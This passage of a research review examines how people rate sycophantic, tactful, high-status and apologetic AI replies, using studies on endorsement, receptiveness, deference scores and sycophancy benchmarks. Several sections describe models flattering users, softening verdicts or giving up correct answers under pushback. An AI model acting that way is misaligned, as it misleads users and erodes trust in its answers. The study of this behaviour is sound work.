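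Even so, the result fits the small effect of warmth in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where endorsement added less to trust in the adviser's integrity when the reply was warm. Their participants also often described affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and endorsement had a stronger effect on the judgments of people who saw the adviser as more objective. A neutral tone may therefore make agreement more persuasive by making it look earned. Sun argues in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that people find this kind of influence much harder to detect than excessive flattery.

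### Agreeable conversations and changes of opinion

People may enjoy talking to an agreeable AI without its agreeableness changing their minds. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in the United Kingdom. Most spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own thoughts. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or gave it no position.

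Participants rated their opinion from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far") before and after. Compared with the control group, the model that argued "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, and the model that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position still moved opinions 0.37 points toward "not far enough". An AI that only echoed each user would not have shifted the group averages this way.

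Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked each transcript in which the AI had avoided any real challenge to the user, either by agreeing or by softening its disagreement until little was left. It marked 98% of conversations with no assigned position and about 87% of those with one. Participants in these accommodating conversations felt more aligned with the AI (by 2.65 points), felt better about the exchange (1.90) and found the AI more persuasive (1.70). These differences are large for this study, in which arguing the "too far" side lowered perceived alignment by 1.07 points relative to having no assigned position.

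Yet accommodation did not predict how much people's opinions changed. The estimate was −0.05 points, but the data are compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the shift in two of the three conversation groups. Accommodation was so common that the comparison depends on only about 40 conversations without it.

Frantzi and colleagues also did not assign accommodation at random, and they treat the result as descriptive. Users who already agreed with the AI would give it little to challenge and would feel aligned with it, even if accommodation had no effect on their experience.

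An experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025), which Ye and colleagues summarise, gives better causal evidence for the same distinction. It separated the effects of validating language from those of one-sided facts. Validation mainly increased people's enjoyment and improved their impression of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

This need not conflict with the finding that endorsement made people surer that they were in the right, because in those experiments the endorsement answered the question people were asking. In the conversations about feminism, an AI could soften its manner while still arguing against the user's view. A pleasant manner may mostly change how users rate the AI, whereas a verdict in their favour can change what they believe.

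### Factual questions and giving way under pressure

People seem less forgiving when an AI agrees with them about facts. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants guessed, consulted a chatbot and then submitted a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version told to agree with whatever they said. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

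Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used and followed it on all three questions. Only 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version did the same. Self-reported trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, though by less than a point on a five-point scale.

To test whether people lost trust in the agreeing chatbot only because it gave them wrong answers, Carro showed the correct answers to half of each group. Among people with the agreeing chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly only for those who saw the correct answers. Carro still concludes that the effect did not depend on seeing them, and other evidence gives this some support. Of the sixteen people who used and followed the agreeing chatbot throughout without seeing any correct answers, fifteen said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and twelve blamed its tendency to agree with them.

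When the chatbot endorses a person's guess, following it means submitting that same guess, so someone who consulted the chatbot, disbelieved it and kept their own answer would still count as having trusted it. The figure of 29 therefore probably overstates trust in the agreeing version.

Other features of the experiment may have exaggerated the loss of trust. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot agreed so extremely that its tone could have put people off, rather than its substance. Carro also rejected the work of 70 other participants, in some cases because the agreeing chatbot had malfunctioned and prioritized accuracy. These exclusions could have made the chatbot look less useful than it was.

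None of this directly tests how people rate an AI that gives up a correct answer. In the faulty loop example, the AI would say that the loop skips the last item, the user would reply, "I'm sure it's fine," and the AI would answer, "You're right, sorry." The experts rated this behaviour most sycophantic. It is a form of open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, a category covered by 44 of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed.

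Researchers have mostly measured how often models agree with users or leave decisions to them, and very few studies have examined how users rate this. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the field's automated tests and other metrics and found that none explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. It recommends calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" when researchers examine only the model's output.

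The nearest experiments don't show whether people give higher ratings to a chatbot that abandons a correct answer when challenged. Carro's chatbot agreed with users from the start, so it had no correct answer to abandon. The chatbots in Sun and Wang's study changed position, but on a matter of opinion and without any challenge from the user. Naveed and Fain's firm chatbot got lower ratings, but they had given it a whole personality, so its refusal to yield may not have been the cause.

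A user who doesn't know the right answer might take an AI's reversal as confirmation that they were right, which would please them, or as a sign that the AI never knew. The second reading seems closer to how Carro's participants reacted. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 74.5% of the experts agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. There is good evidence for this when people ask for a verdict on their own behaviour, but it is still largely an assumption when an AI abandons a correct fact.

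### Leaving the decision to the user

Suppose someone asks an AI which of two savings accounts to choose. The AI can just list the interest rates and fees, or it can also recommend an account. If it doesn't recommend one, it leaves the decision to the user, but it can still state the facts firmly and without flattering the user.

Wiesenfeld and Nov, in *Autonomy or Guidance*, asked people what they would want from an adviser in a health scenario and a finance scenario. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred to get only information from an AI, but information with a recommendation from a human expert. Wiesenfeld and Nov interpret this to mean that people think AI and human experts should have different roles.

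People may also doubt that an AI's recommendation is as good as an expert's. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues offers some support for this. All participants read AI-written replies, but those who were told that a person had written them rated the quality 0.64 points higher and the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher. If people give less credit to the same words when they come from an AI, they have a reason to want only information from it, not a recommendation.

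This preference may depend on how designers present the AI. *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, a blog post about the study, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on earlier research in which people were more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI. That difference nearly disappeared when the AI had human-like qualities.

The participants were also describing what they would want rather than rating answers they had received. Wiesenfeld and Nov point out that many people use AI systems that make decisions for them, even though participants in their study strongly preferred autonomy. In experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, people said they wanted accuracy but then chose confident falsehoods. Similarly, someone who asks an AI for "just the facts" might rate a reply higher if it also tells them they were right.

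*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how people choose between AI advisers whose decisions and reasoning match their own values to different degrees. Participants sometimes preferred an adviser that did not recommend the option that best fitted their measured values. But more of them opted out when they considered the same advisers for tasks in which the AI would have more autonomy. People may therefore welcome a recommendation that differs from their inclination and still not want the AI to act on it for them.

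## How people rate a tactful answer that does not give way

An AI can disagree with a user tactfully instead of contradicting them bluntly or giving way. When Isley and colleagues showed people blunt and tactful replies with the same verdict, people preferred the tactful ones. The preference was strong when humans had written the original replies but slight when AI models had, probably because their replies were already fairly tactful.

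### What makes a reply receptive

The research on this kind of tact comes from studies of people arguing with each other. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, define receptiveness as using language to communicate a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views.

For the user who likes a poem that the model considers poor, Isley and colleagues set out four possible replies.

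| | Keeps its judgment | Drops its judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Understands why the user likes the poem, but finds important flaws in it | Understands why the user likes the poem, and calls it excellent |
| Dismissive | Calls the poem bad and the user wrong to like it | Says only that it likes the poem |

A fair test of tact compares replies that differ in tact but keep the same judgment, and some experiments change both at once. For example, Naveed and Fain told one version of their chatbot to raise concerns gently, after affirming what was reasonable in the user's view, and to move toward the user's position after any pushback. If people rate that version differently from a firm one, either instruction could be the reason.

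Yeomans and colleagues built an algorithm that identifies receptive language from particular words and phrases. Isley and colleagues adapted the idea by having an LLM judge score ten features of a reply from 0 (absent) to 4 (dominant). They found the weights that best predicted the receptiveness ratings people had already given 2,860 texts. The table applies the ten features to the example of the user with the faulty loop.

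| Feature | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting the other person to say more | "How did you choose where the loop ends?" | +0.179 |
| Acknowledging their perspective | "I can see why it looks right." | +0.130 |
| Emphasising agreement | "We both want it to process every item." | +0.117 |
| Hedging | "I think it may stop early." | +0.107 |
| Positive reframing | "Let's get it to reach the last item." | +0.042 |
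| Explicit disagreement | "I disagree." | −0.084 |
| Negation | "That's not true." | −0.103 |
| Dismissive limiters | "You're just guessing." | −0.118 |
| Confrontational questions | "How can you possibly think this works?" | −0.122 |
| Hostility | "This code is pathetic." | −0.351 |

The receptiveness score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the feature scores. Adding a clear acknowledgment (from 0 to 2) raises the total by 0.26, while removing a clear insult (from 2 to 0) raises it by 0.70, so a rude reply can score much higher on receptiveness just by becoming less rude.

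The score is also only a rough guide to how receptive people find a text. It had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.34 for an existing software package.

Hedging counts toward receptiveness, but a receptive reply doesn't need much of it. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a follow-up to the 2020 study, measures receptiveness by counting words and phrases instead of using an LLM judge. In its model, acknowledgment and agreement each have a weight of about 0.26, compared with 0.04 for hedges. So even if people mark hedges down, they may still like a receptive reply that states its conclusion plainly.

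Receptive language seems to help people who disagree. In a study by Yeomans and colleagues, government executives discussed contentious policies. Those whose partners found them more receptive were also seen as better teammates and advisers, but the executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict this. In another study, Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. That finding is only a correlation, but the researchers also gave writers a "recipe" for receptiveness in an experiment, and readers found the messages of those who followed it more persuasive.

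In the follow-up study's experiments, training one person to be receptive made their political opponent more receptive too. This was the opposite of a possible drawback, that a receptive speaker might seem less certain and so encourage an opponent to argue more dogmatically.

### Blunt and tactful versions of the same verdict

Isley and colleagues tested whether people also prefer receptive language when the reply tells someone they behaved badly. They took 100 posts from the Reddit forum on personal conflicts, each with a reply that blamed the asker. People had written half of the replies, and AI models had written the other half. Language models then rewrote every reply to be more receptive while still blaming the asker.

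The instructions for rewriting the human replies include an example about someone who dismissed reserved parking spots as a publicity stunt. The example's rewrite keeps the verdict that this person is in the wrong and the original reasons, such as safety for parents with young children, but adds a concession that spots which often sit empty can look like a stunt.

Each of the 200 participants judged five posts. They first said whether the asker was in the wrong, and then saw the original reply and the rewrite side by side in random order. They rated the quality of each from 1 to 7. They also said which reply the asker would be more likely to listen to, and which commenter they would rather consult about a problem of their own. Both answers used a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite).

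| Average advantage of the receptive rewrite | Human-written original | Model-written original |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, all participants | +1.50 | +0.13 |
| Quality, participants who blamed the asker | +1.66 | +0.12 |
| Asker would listen, all participants | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| Asker would listen, participants who blamed the asker | +1.17 | +0.28 |
| Would consult, all participants | +0.99 | +0.20 |
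| Would consult, participants who blamed the asker | +1.09 | +0.26 |

Participants blamed the asker 61.9% of the time. Someone who sympathised with the asker might have preferred the rewrite only because it sounded less harsh toward a person they considered innocent. Participants who blamed the asker had no such reason, yet they preferred the rewrites of human replies by an even larger margin. Their quality ratings for model-written replies are less conclusive, being compatible with anything from a loss of 0.03 points to a gain of 0.28, but they favoured those rewrites on the other two questions.

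Weaker rewriting isn't the main reason that model replies gained less in quality ratings than human replies did. Rewriting raised the receptiveness of human replies by 2.70 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores of human comments vary) and that of model replies by 2.20. Model replies therefore had about four-fifths of the human replies' increase in receptiveness, but less than a tenth of their gain in quality ratings.

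Isley and colleagues point instead to how receptive the replies were before rewriting. The model-written originals were 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones, and people's preference for the rewrite shrank as the original became more receptive. On the question of which reply the asker would listen to, that preference fell by 0.35 points per standard deviation. The difference in receptiveness therefore predicts that the preference would be about 0.49 points weaker for model replies than for human ones, roughly two-thirds of the actual gap of 0.76. Even this may overstate the effect of the original's receptiveness, because the 0.35 comes from human and model replies pooled together and could reflect other differences between them.

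One such difference is that the human comments often used harsher language. The researchers removed profanity before the experiment, but a comment can be insulting without it. In an extreme example from their wider dataset, a commenter tells the asker to "grow up". The instructions for rewriting human comments allowed the model to drop sarcasm and gotcha questions. Part of the 1.50-point gain may therefore come from people's dislike of insults, which chatbots rarely use.

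The rewriting also replaced human prose with a language model's, and Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have been more fluent as well as more receptive. Length is a less likely explanation, since the rewriting lengthened the human replies by only 6.5 words on average and adjusting for length barely changed the results.

The model-written replies are a better guide to how people rate chatbots, because models wrote both versions. They suggest that extra tact raises a current chatbot's ratings only slightly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, taking the user's side raised quality ratings by 0.46 to 0.90 points, also on seven-point scales. The two studies are hard to compare, but tact seems unlikely to make up for all the approval a model loses by disagreeing. Isley and colleagues didn't test this, since none of their replies cleared the asker of blame.

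The researchers also did not completely rule out a preference for milder criticism. They screened the replies by hand to confirm that both versions blamed the asker, but their automated check counted a softer "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict. In another example from the rewriting instructions, a commenter orders a parent to take their daughter to a Pride event where she will feel welcome. In the approved rewrite, the commenter says that doing so is part of being a good parent. The advice is the same but the rebuke is gentler, and participants may have liked that gentleness more than any sign that the commenter had listened.

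The participants also stated their preferences as onlookers. Someone who has just been told they were wrong might care more about the verdict than its phrasing, or might need the tact more than an onlooker does. Isley and colleagues cite some evidence of effects on people in the conversation from other experiments, in which talking with a receptive AI made people more willing to engage with opposing views.

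All of the posts concerned moral advice. Isley and colleagues expect similar results on other topics, but a user with a broken loop in their code has less pride at stake than someone accused of mistreating a friend. That user may like being told "I can see why it looks right", or may just want the fix.

### Whether asking for tact changes the verdict

Developers could tell a model to be more tactful, but that might also make it more lenient. To check for this, Isley and colleagues needed a measure of deference that did not depend on tone.

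They gave a model the same conflict twice. In the first-person version, the user describes their own behaviour and asks whether they were in the wrong. In the third-person version, the user is "Person A" and the model has no reason to please them. An LLM judge then compares how much fault the two replies assign. A pair scores 1 if the model is softer on the user in the first-person version, 0 if it is harsher, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. The average over many conflicts is the deference score, which can also be written as

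deference = 0.5 + (share of cases softer − share of cases harsher) / 2

A score of 0.5 means no overall shift for or against the user. A score of 0.56 means the share of cases where the model went easier on the user was 12 percentage points larger than the share where it went harder on them.

This method compares the model with itself, so it avoids the dispute over how often people would endorse the user. That is useful for moral questions, where a model can disagree with the crowd without being deferential. Even when the top Reddit comment and the model both blamed the asker, participants said 27% of the time that the asker was not in the wrong.

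The score is an average, so a model that was too soft in 30% of cases and too harsh in another 30% would still get a perfect 0.5. It also depends on what the judge counts as the same verdict. In one case, where a user had called a friend's opinion stupid, one reply told the user plainly that they were in the wrong, while the other said that Person A had acted only "slightly wrongly". The judge treated these as the same verdict because both replies criticised the insult, and Isley and colleagues accept that others might disagree.

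Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50 on this measure of independence. Meta's older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The first three differed much more in receptiveness, with GPT-5.6 Terra well ahead of the other two.

The researchers then tried two ways of making Claude and Gemini more receptive. They either instructed the model to use receptive language or had it write its normal reply and then rewrite it receptively, keeping the same verdict and reasons.

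| Deference score | No instruction | Told to be receptive | Normal reply first, then a receptive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The instruction made both models more lenient with the user, even though it said the techniques were not for conceding. On the 200 conflicts tested, Claude's harsher judgments of the user outnumbered its softer ones by 12 without the instruction. With the instruction, the softer judgments outnumbered the harsher ones by 24. Training models to be warmer can have a similar side effect.

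The two-step process mostly prevented this and still raised receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini. Plausibly, a model that decides on its answer while phrasing it can let a sympathetic opening influence the verdict, but a model working from a finished draft already has a verdict to preserve.

### When sycophancy tests penalise tact

Making a model more receptive in this way might worsen its results on tests for sycophancy. Isley and colleagues scored replies on four signs of social sycophancy. Three came from *ELEPHANT* (2025): validating the user, giving advice indirectly, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. The fourth, from an earlier test, was being more positive than a comparison reply.

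They looked only at replies that blamed the asker, so none of these replies gave the asker the verdict they presumably wanted. Replies with more signs of sycophancy still tended to be more receptive (correlation 0.64). When GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the human comments to be more receptive, the comments' sycophancy scores rose sharply, although a separate check found that 97.9% kept their verdict. Almost every rewrite counted as validating or more positive.

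Some of this overlap exists by definition, because the validation test checks whether a reply shows understanding of the user's feelings or perspective, and the rewriting instructions told the model to show that it had listened. This supports the researchers' complaint, since a test that treats listening as a sign of sycophancy will penalise a reply that shows it, even if the reply doesn't give way. Their evidence on framing is weaker because, as they disclose, their scoring prompt for it accidentally included some instructions about validation.

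Isley and colleagues also found that some harsh replies had been scored as validating because they sympathised with someone else in the story, such as the asker's girlfriend. They rewrote the scoring prompt to prevent this, but the published *ELEPHANT* scores they checked contained the same error.

The criticism doesn't apply equally to everything *ELEPHANT* measures. Its fourth dimension, moral sycophancy, means siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because a model can't consistently favour both sides. Tact alone wouldn't make a model do this, and Isley and colleagues left this dimension out of their score. *ELEPHANT* itself acknowledges that validation and indirect language reflect wording more than content.

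The distinction between tact and deference affects how people judge particular models. OpenAI reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model still looked substantially sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. Part of that result could be tact rather than deference, but the combined score doesn't separate the two.

People may also find it hard to tell empathy from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that perceived sycophancy was consistently linked with empathy when people described how a chatbot came across. If users read an empathetic reply as sycophantic, better automated tests won't fully solve the problem.

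In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) propose scoring sycophancy and empathy separately. They give the example of a user who believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply says clearly that the earth is round and acknowledges the humiliation. Agreeing that the earth is flat would be sycophantic, while a lecture on physics that ignored the user's distress would fail on empathy. Under their rules, if a user's draft contains an unsupported accusation, a reply that opens with praise and buries the objection among minor edits still counts as sycophantic.

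Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a particular answer. The models tended to give way or, when told to prioritise accuracy, to become cold and dismissive. Isley and colleagues avoided both problems in single replies with their two-step process, but they didn't test it on a user who keeps arguing.

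## How people rate a submissive or low-status tone

A tactful reply can still sound confident, but a low-status one sounds more like a request, as in "Could I just mention that the loop skips the last item?"

In large collections of preference judgments, the chosen answers sound slightly higher in status than the rejected ones. The rejected answers may also have been worse in other ways, so the difference isn't strong evidence that people dislike a humble tone. In the 1990s, researchers changed a computer's manner but kept its information the same, and neither a dominant nor a submissive style got significantly better ratings overall.

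### How the status score works

Most of the evidence on status comes from *HumT DumT*, in which Cheng and colleagues scored hundreds of thousands of texts automatically. They used GPT-2 to calculate how probable each text is after "He commanded" and two similar phrases, and how probable it is after "He pleaded" and two others. The status score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

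One AI output that scored above zero was "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance". Suppose, with invented numbers, that its probabilities add up to 11 in a billion after the three commanding phrases and 10 in a billion after the other three. The ratio is 1.1, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.10, so the sentence fits a commanding speaker slightly better than a pleading one. "How do you manage your time?" scored below zero, as expected, because it fits naturally after "He asked". If its totals were 10 and 11 in a billion, its score would be about −0.10.

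A companion score measures human-like tone by comparing how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said". "Hello!" scores positive because a person is much more likely to say it than a thing is, while a string of computer code scores negative.

### Status in chosen and rejected answers

Cheng and colleagues applied both scores to five preference datasets. The table shows how the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones, and all ten differences are statistically significant.

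| Dataset | Human-like tone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | −4% | +5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | −2% | +2% |
| Chatbot Arena | −1% | +1% |
| UltraFeedback | −1% | +1% |
| HH-RLHF | −1% | +1% |

The percentages compare the ratios of "commanding" to "pleading" probability before the logarithm is taken. In PRISM, this ratio was 5% higher for chosen answers, which doesn't mean that people picked the higher-status answer 5% more often. ChatGPT's answers scored 4% higher in status than people's answers to the same questions. The gap in PRISM is therefore about as large as the familiar difference in style between ChatGPT and people, but the gaps in the other datasets are slight.

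In PRISM, chosen answers had an average score of 0.04 for human-like tone and rejected answers had 0.08, which correspond to ratios of about 1.04 and 1.08. One sentence in the paper swaps these averages, but in the paper's figure and conclusion, the rejected answers are more human-like.

The two columns show largely the same finding, because human-like tone and status had a correlation of −0.80. An answer that sounds like a particular person usually also sounds low-status, like someone asking or pleading. The correlation was weaker in ordinary web text, at −0.46.

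Only three of the five datasets directly record people judging chatbots, and two of those show a difference of only 1%. The remaining two are UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4, and Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on Reddit users' votes on comments that other people wrote.

Greetings were the only PRISM topic where the pattern reversed. Chosen replies to greetings sounded 3% more human-like and 2% lower in status, though neither difference is statistically significant. The reversal would make sense if people prefer "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query." In conversations about elections and political parties, chosen answers scored 6% higher in status.

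### Whether status explains the choices

The status score may partly measure whether a text sounds like an encyclopedia. High-status texts tended to have longer sentences and more analytical language, while low-status ones had more question marks and more uses of "I". "Advent is a Christian season of hope and preparation" scored above zero though it isn't a command, and "No, I remember our conversation" scored below zero despite flatly contradicting the other speaker. Someone who just wants information could easily prefer the high-status answer without caring about status.

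GPT-2 also processed only the first 300 characters of each text, or about 50 words. Opening pleasantries therefore heavily affect a long answer's score, while its ending has no effect. A reply that opens with "Happy to help!" and then gives several paragraphs of firm instructions could get a low score.

Another problem is that older, weaker models may have sounded humbler and given worse answers. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, but they didn't adjust for which model wrote each one. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make code asynchronous. The rejected reply, from the 13-billion-parameter Llama, reads "No problem, I can help you with that!" The preferred reply, from Anthropic's first Claude model, starts listing ways to do it. In another, a user asks how old the AI is, and the rejected reply is "i am 30 years old". Raters had good reasons to reject both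 replies, whatever they thought of the tone.

Cheng and colleagues then ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs in which the chosen answer was the less human-like one, and picked 500 new prompts on which the trained model sounded clearly less human-like than the original. They recruited 492 Americans and collected three judgments on each pair of answers. By majority vote, the trained model's answer won on 40% of the prompts and the original model's on 36%. The difference, about 20 prompts, is not statistically significant.

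Training also changed the content of the answers, not only their tone. When a user wrote that abortion was murder and asked for the AI's thoughts, the original model replied that it was not a medical professional and asked what the user thought. The trained model described the opposing views. Participants who preferred the trained model often said its answers were more detailed or more to the point, while some who preferred the original called it friendlier. Cheng and colleagues also selected these pairs for human-like tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of status.

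A study using a different method partly supports the idea that people prefer an assured manner. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers measured how closely those marks matched users' votes, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

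More confident statements scored +0.10, almost the same as greater factual correctness (+0.11). A more avoidant tone scored −0.07, and acknowledging limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. These relationships are weak. If one reply in every pair had been more confident, a score of +0.10 would mean that voters chose the more confident reply 55% of the time. Findeis and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether any trait caused the votes.

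Their results for PRISM make a preference for commanding language less plausible. People in that dataset favoured confident answers, but they also favoured more polite and less casual language, and politeness is not typical of someone who commands and demands. Cheng and colleagues found the largest difference in status in PRISM. A preference for formal, informative prose would fit both results better.

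Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, came closer to separating style from content by keeping only pairs of answers with similar meanings. They measured nine features of style. Authoritative wording made a significant difference in only one of their three datasets, where it lowered the odds that people would choose an answer by 11.1%. In another dataset, people were more likely to choose friendlier answers.

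### Dominant and submissive computers

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then had each person work through a problem-solving task with a computer. The dominant computer used assertions and commands, displayed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one used questions and suggestions, displayed low confidence and always went second. The researchers wrote all the responses in advance and kept the underlying information the same for both computers.

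Participants noticed the difference in manner but didn't rate either computer as significantly more competent or friendly. They preferred the computer whose manner, dominant or submissive, matched their own. Participants with a matching computer rated it as more competent and friendlier, and were more satisfied with both the interaction and their own performance.

Matching had a large effect on rated competence, about one standard deviation by a rough calculation from the published statistics. By the same calculation, the two computers' competence ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Only 24 people used each computer, too few to distinguish a gap of that size from zero, so it remains uncertain whether one computer was rated higher overall. The experiment also changed expressed confidence and turn order along with tone, so it can't separate the effect of low status from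 that of hedging.

In *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, Moon and Nass (1996) followed this up with 88 people and two rounds of interaction. Some computers kept the same style in both rounds, while others switched styles after the first. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rating | Became similar to the user | Similar throughout | Became different from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attraction | 6.06 | 5.12 | 5.91 |
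| Intellectual attraction | 7.03 | 6.30 | 5.96 |
| Usefulness | 7.20 | 5.98 | 5.88 |
| Emotional satisfaction | 6.92 | 6.07 | 5.81 |

People gave the highest ratings to a computer that started out different from them and then became like them. Moon and Nass explain this with a theory from social psychology that people respond more strongly to gaining someone's rewarding behaviour than to having it all along. Submissive users favoured a computer that began by giving commands and ended by making suggestions.

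A computer that matched the user throughout scored only slightly higher on three measures than one that moved away from the user's style, and 0.79 points lower on social attraction. These results don't fit a simple rule that people like a computer that resembles them. Moon and Nass's comparisons leave out the computer that differed from the user in both rounds. Comparing it with the computer that matched throughout would have been the most direct test of whether matching helps.

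### Whether different users want different styles

Later research on matching an agent's personality to the user's has produced mixed results. *Vibe Check* (2025) reviews several of these studies. In one, people disclosed more personal information to an agent whose dominance matched their own. But Isbister and Nass found that users tended to favour a character whose personality complemented theirs, and a test of a text-based health assistant found no significant benefit from matching.

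The effect may also occur in only some users. *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024) describes research in which agreeable people tended to prefer agreeable chatbots, but disagreeable people didn't necessarily prefer disagreeable ones. So a user who is blunt with a chatbot may still want a polite answer.

If people do differ in this way, average preferences could hide those differences. If half the raters strongly preferred a commanding answer and the other half equally strongly preferred a deferential-sounding one, the average would show no preference. Cheng and colleagues looked for differences in PRISM by race, gender, age and familiarity with LLMs, and found no statistically significant ones. However, they didn't test for differences by personality, where Nass and colleagues had found their effect.

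Chevi and colleagues measured the personalities of ten British adults who used LLMs daily, and had them adjust the style of GPT-4o-mini's answers with sliders until they got the version they liked best. People who were more agreeable or more open to experience preferred more authoritative answers, while people who scored higher on neuroticism preferred less authoritative ones.

These results are too weak to base a design on. The 162 choices left after filtering came from just ten people, so one or two unusual participants could produce an apparent effect of personality. Chevi and colleagues also tested nine style features against five personality traits and a measure of trust. With 54 combinations, about three would look statistically significant by chance alone. The researchers call the study preliminary and urge caution.

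### Apologies and self-deprecation

Frequent apologies are a familiar way for a chatbot to sound submissive. Google's *Apologies*, a guidance page for designers of conversational assistants, recommends generally avoiding apologies and offering solutions instead, because saying "sorry" too often can undermine users' confidence. The advice is plausible, but users' reactions depend a lot on what the apology contains.

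One participant in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry" because AI systems "do not feel things". The AI was replying to a user who had asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, and it had opened with condolences. The participant was objecting to insincere sympathy, not to an apology for a mistake, so the complaint isn't evidence that people dislike a submissive tone.

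In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a wrong booking time, invented a citation or made a sexist career suggestion. Participants then chose between two apologies for the mistake, each followed by the same correction.

A rote apology was just "I'm sorry." An explanatory one added a cause, such as overlooking a time difference. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the inconvenience or harm to the user.

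People chose explanatory apologies most often overall and rote ones least often. The order depended on the mistake, though:

- For the wrong booking time, people preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one, and both to the rote one.
- For the sexist suggestion, they preferred the empathic apology to either of the others. Some saw the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, as an excuse.
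- For the invented citation, no preference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Few participants complained that an apology sounded submissive. People called the apology too deferential, submissive or grovelling in 2.65% of rejections of empathic apologies, and made a similar complaint in 2.54% of rejections of explanatory ones. They objected far more often to unnecessary information, in 13.72% of rejections of empathic apologies and 18.59% of rejections of explanatory ones. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked that it was short.

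This suggests that an ordinary apology doesn't put many people off by sounding humble. But every option included an apology, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred the correction alone. The fictional user also thanked the chatbot at the end of every conversation, which may have made all the apologies seem more successful than they would in real use.

None of the apologies were self-deprecating either. The chatbot blamed its training data or an oversight but never called itself useless. The "hopeless assistant" reply in the loop example is much more self-deprecating than anything participants saw, so their tolerance for a brief apology may not extend to it.

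Earlier research that Ashktorab and colleagues review suggests that a system can accept blame without seeming less capable. People found robots more likable when the robots apologised, and more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the error. Explanations that accepted responsibility preserved trust better than ones that shifted the blame. In one study, however, machine-like agents regained trust more effectively by blaming outside causes.

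People's preferences also varied with how they thought of chatbots. Those who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, and the odds rose by about 15% for each point on a seven-point scale. Those who didn't enjoy it tended to choose rote apologies. People who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour favoured explanations. More surprisingly, people who considered chatbots less capable of thought and feeling had a stronger preference for the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that such people may value social cues more because the cues make the exchange feel more considerate. If so, some users can like an empathic apology without believing that the chatbot feels sorry.

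## How people respond to machines that show vulnerability

A chatbot that claims to be worried, lonely or ashamed goes further than one that admits a mistake by apologizing for a wrong booking time. Researchers first tested claims of such feelings with robots. People found the vulnerable robots warmer and, in groups, talked more around them, but there is little evidence that they thought these robots were more capable.

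There is less evidence on chatbots, and it is less favourable. In the best experiment on neediness, a clingy message kept people chatting slightly longer, but not because they enjoyed it. The evidence on how people react to models that berate themselves is only anecdotal.

### Three experiments with robots

In *Tell Me More*, Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues (2016) had 61 high-school students build a simple electronic circuit with a robot tutor, a small box with a screen for a face. A researcher in another room triggered its prewritten lines. The robot guided all the students through the same task and asked them the same personal questions, such as whether they worried about not doing well.

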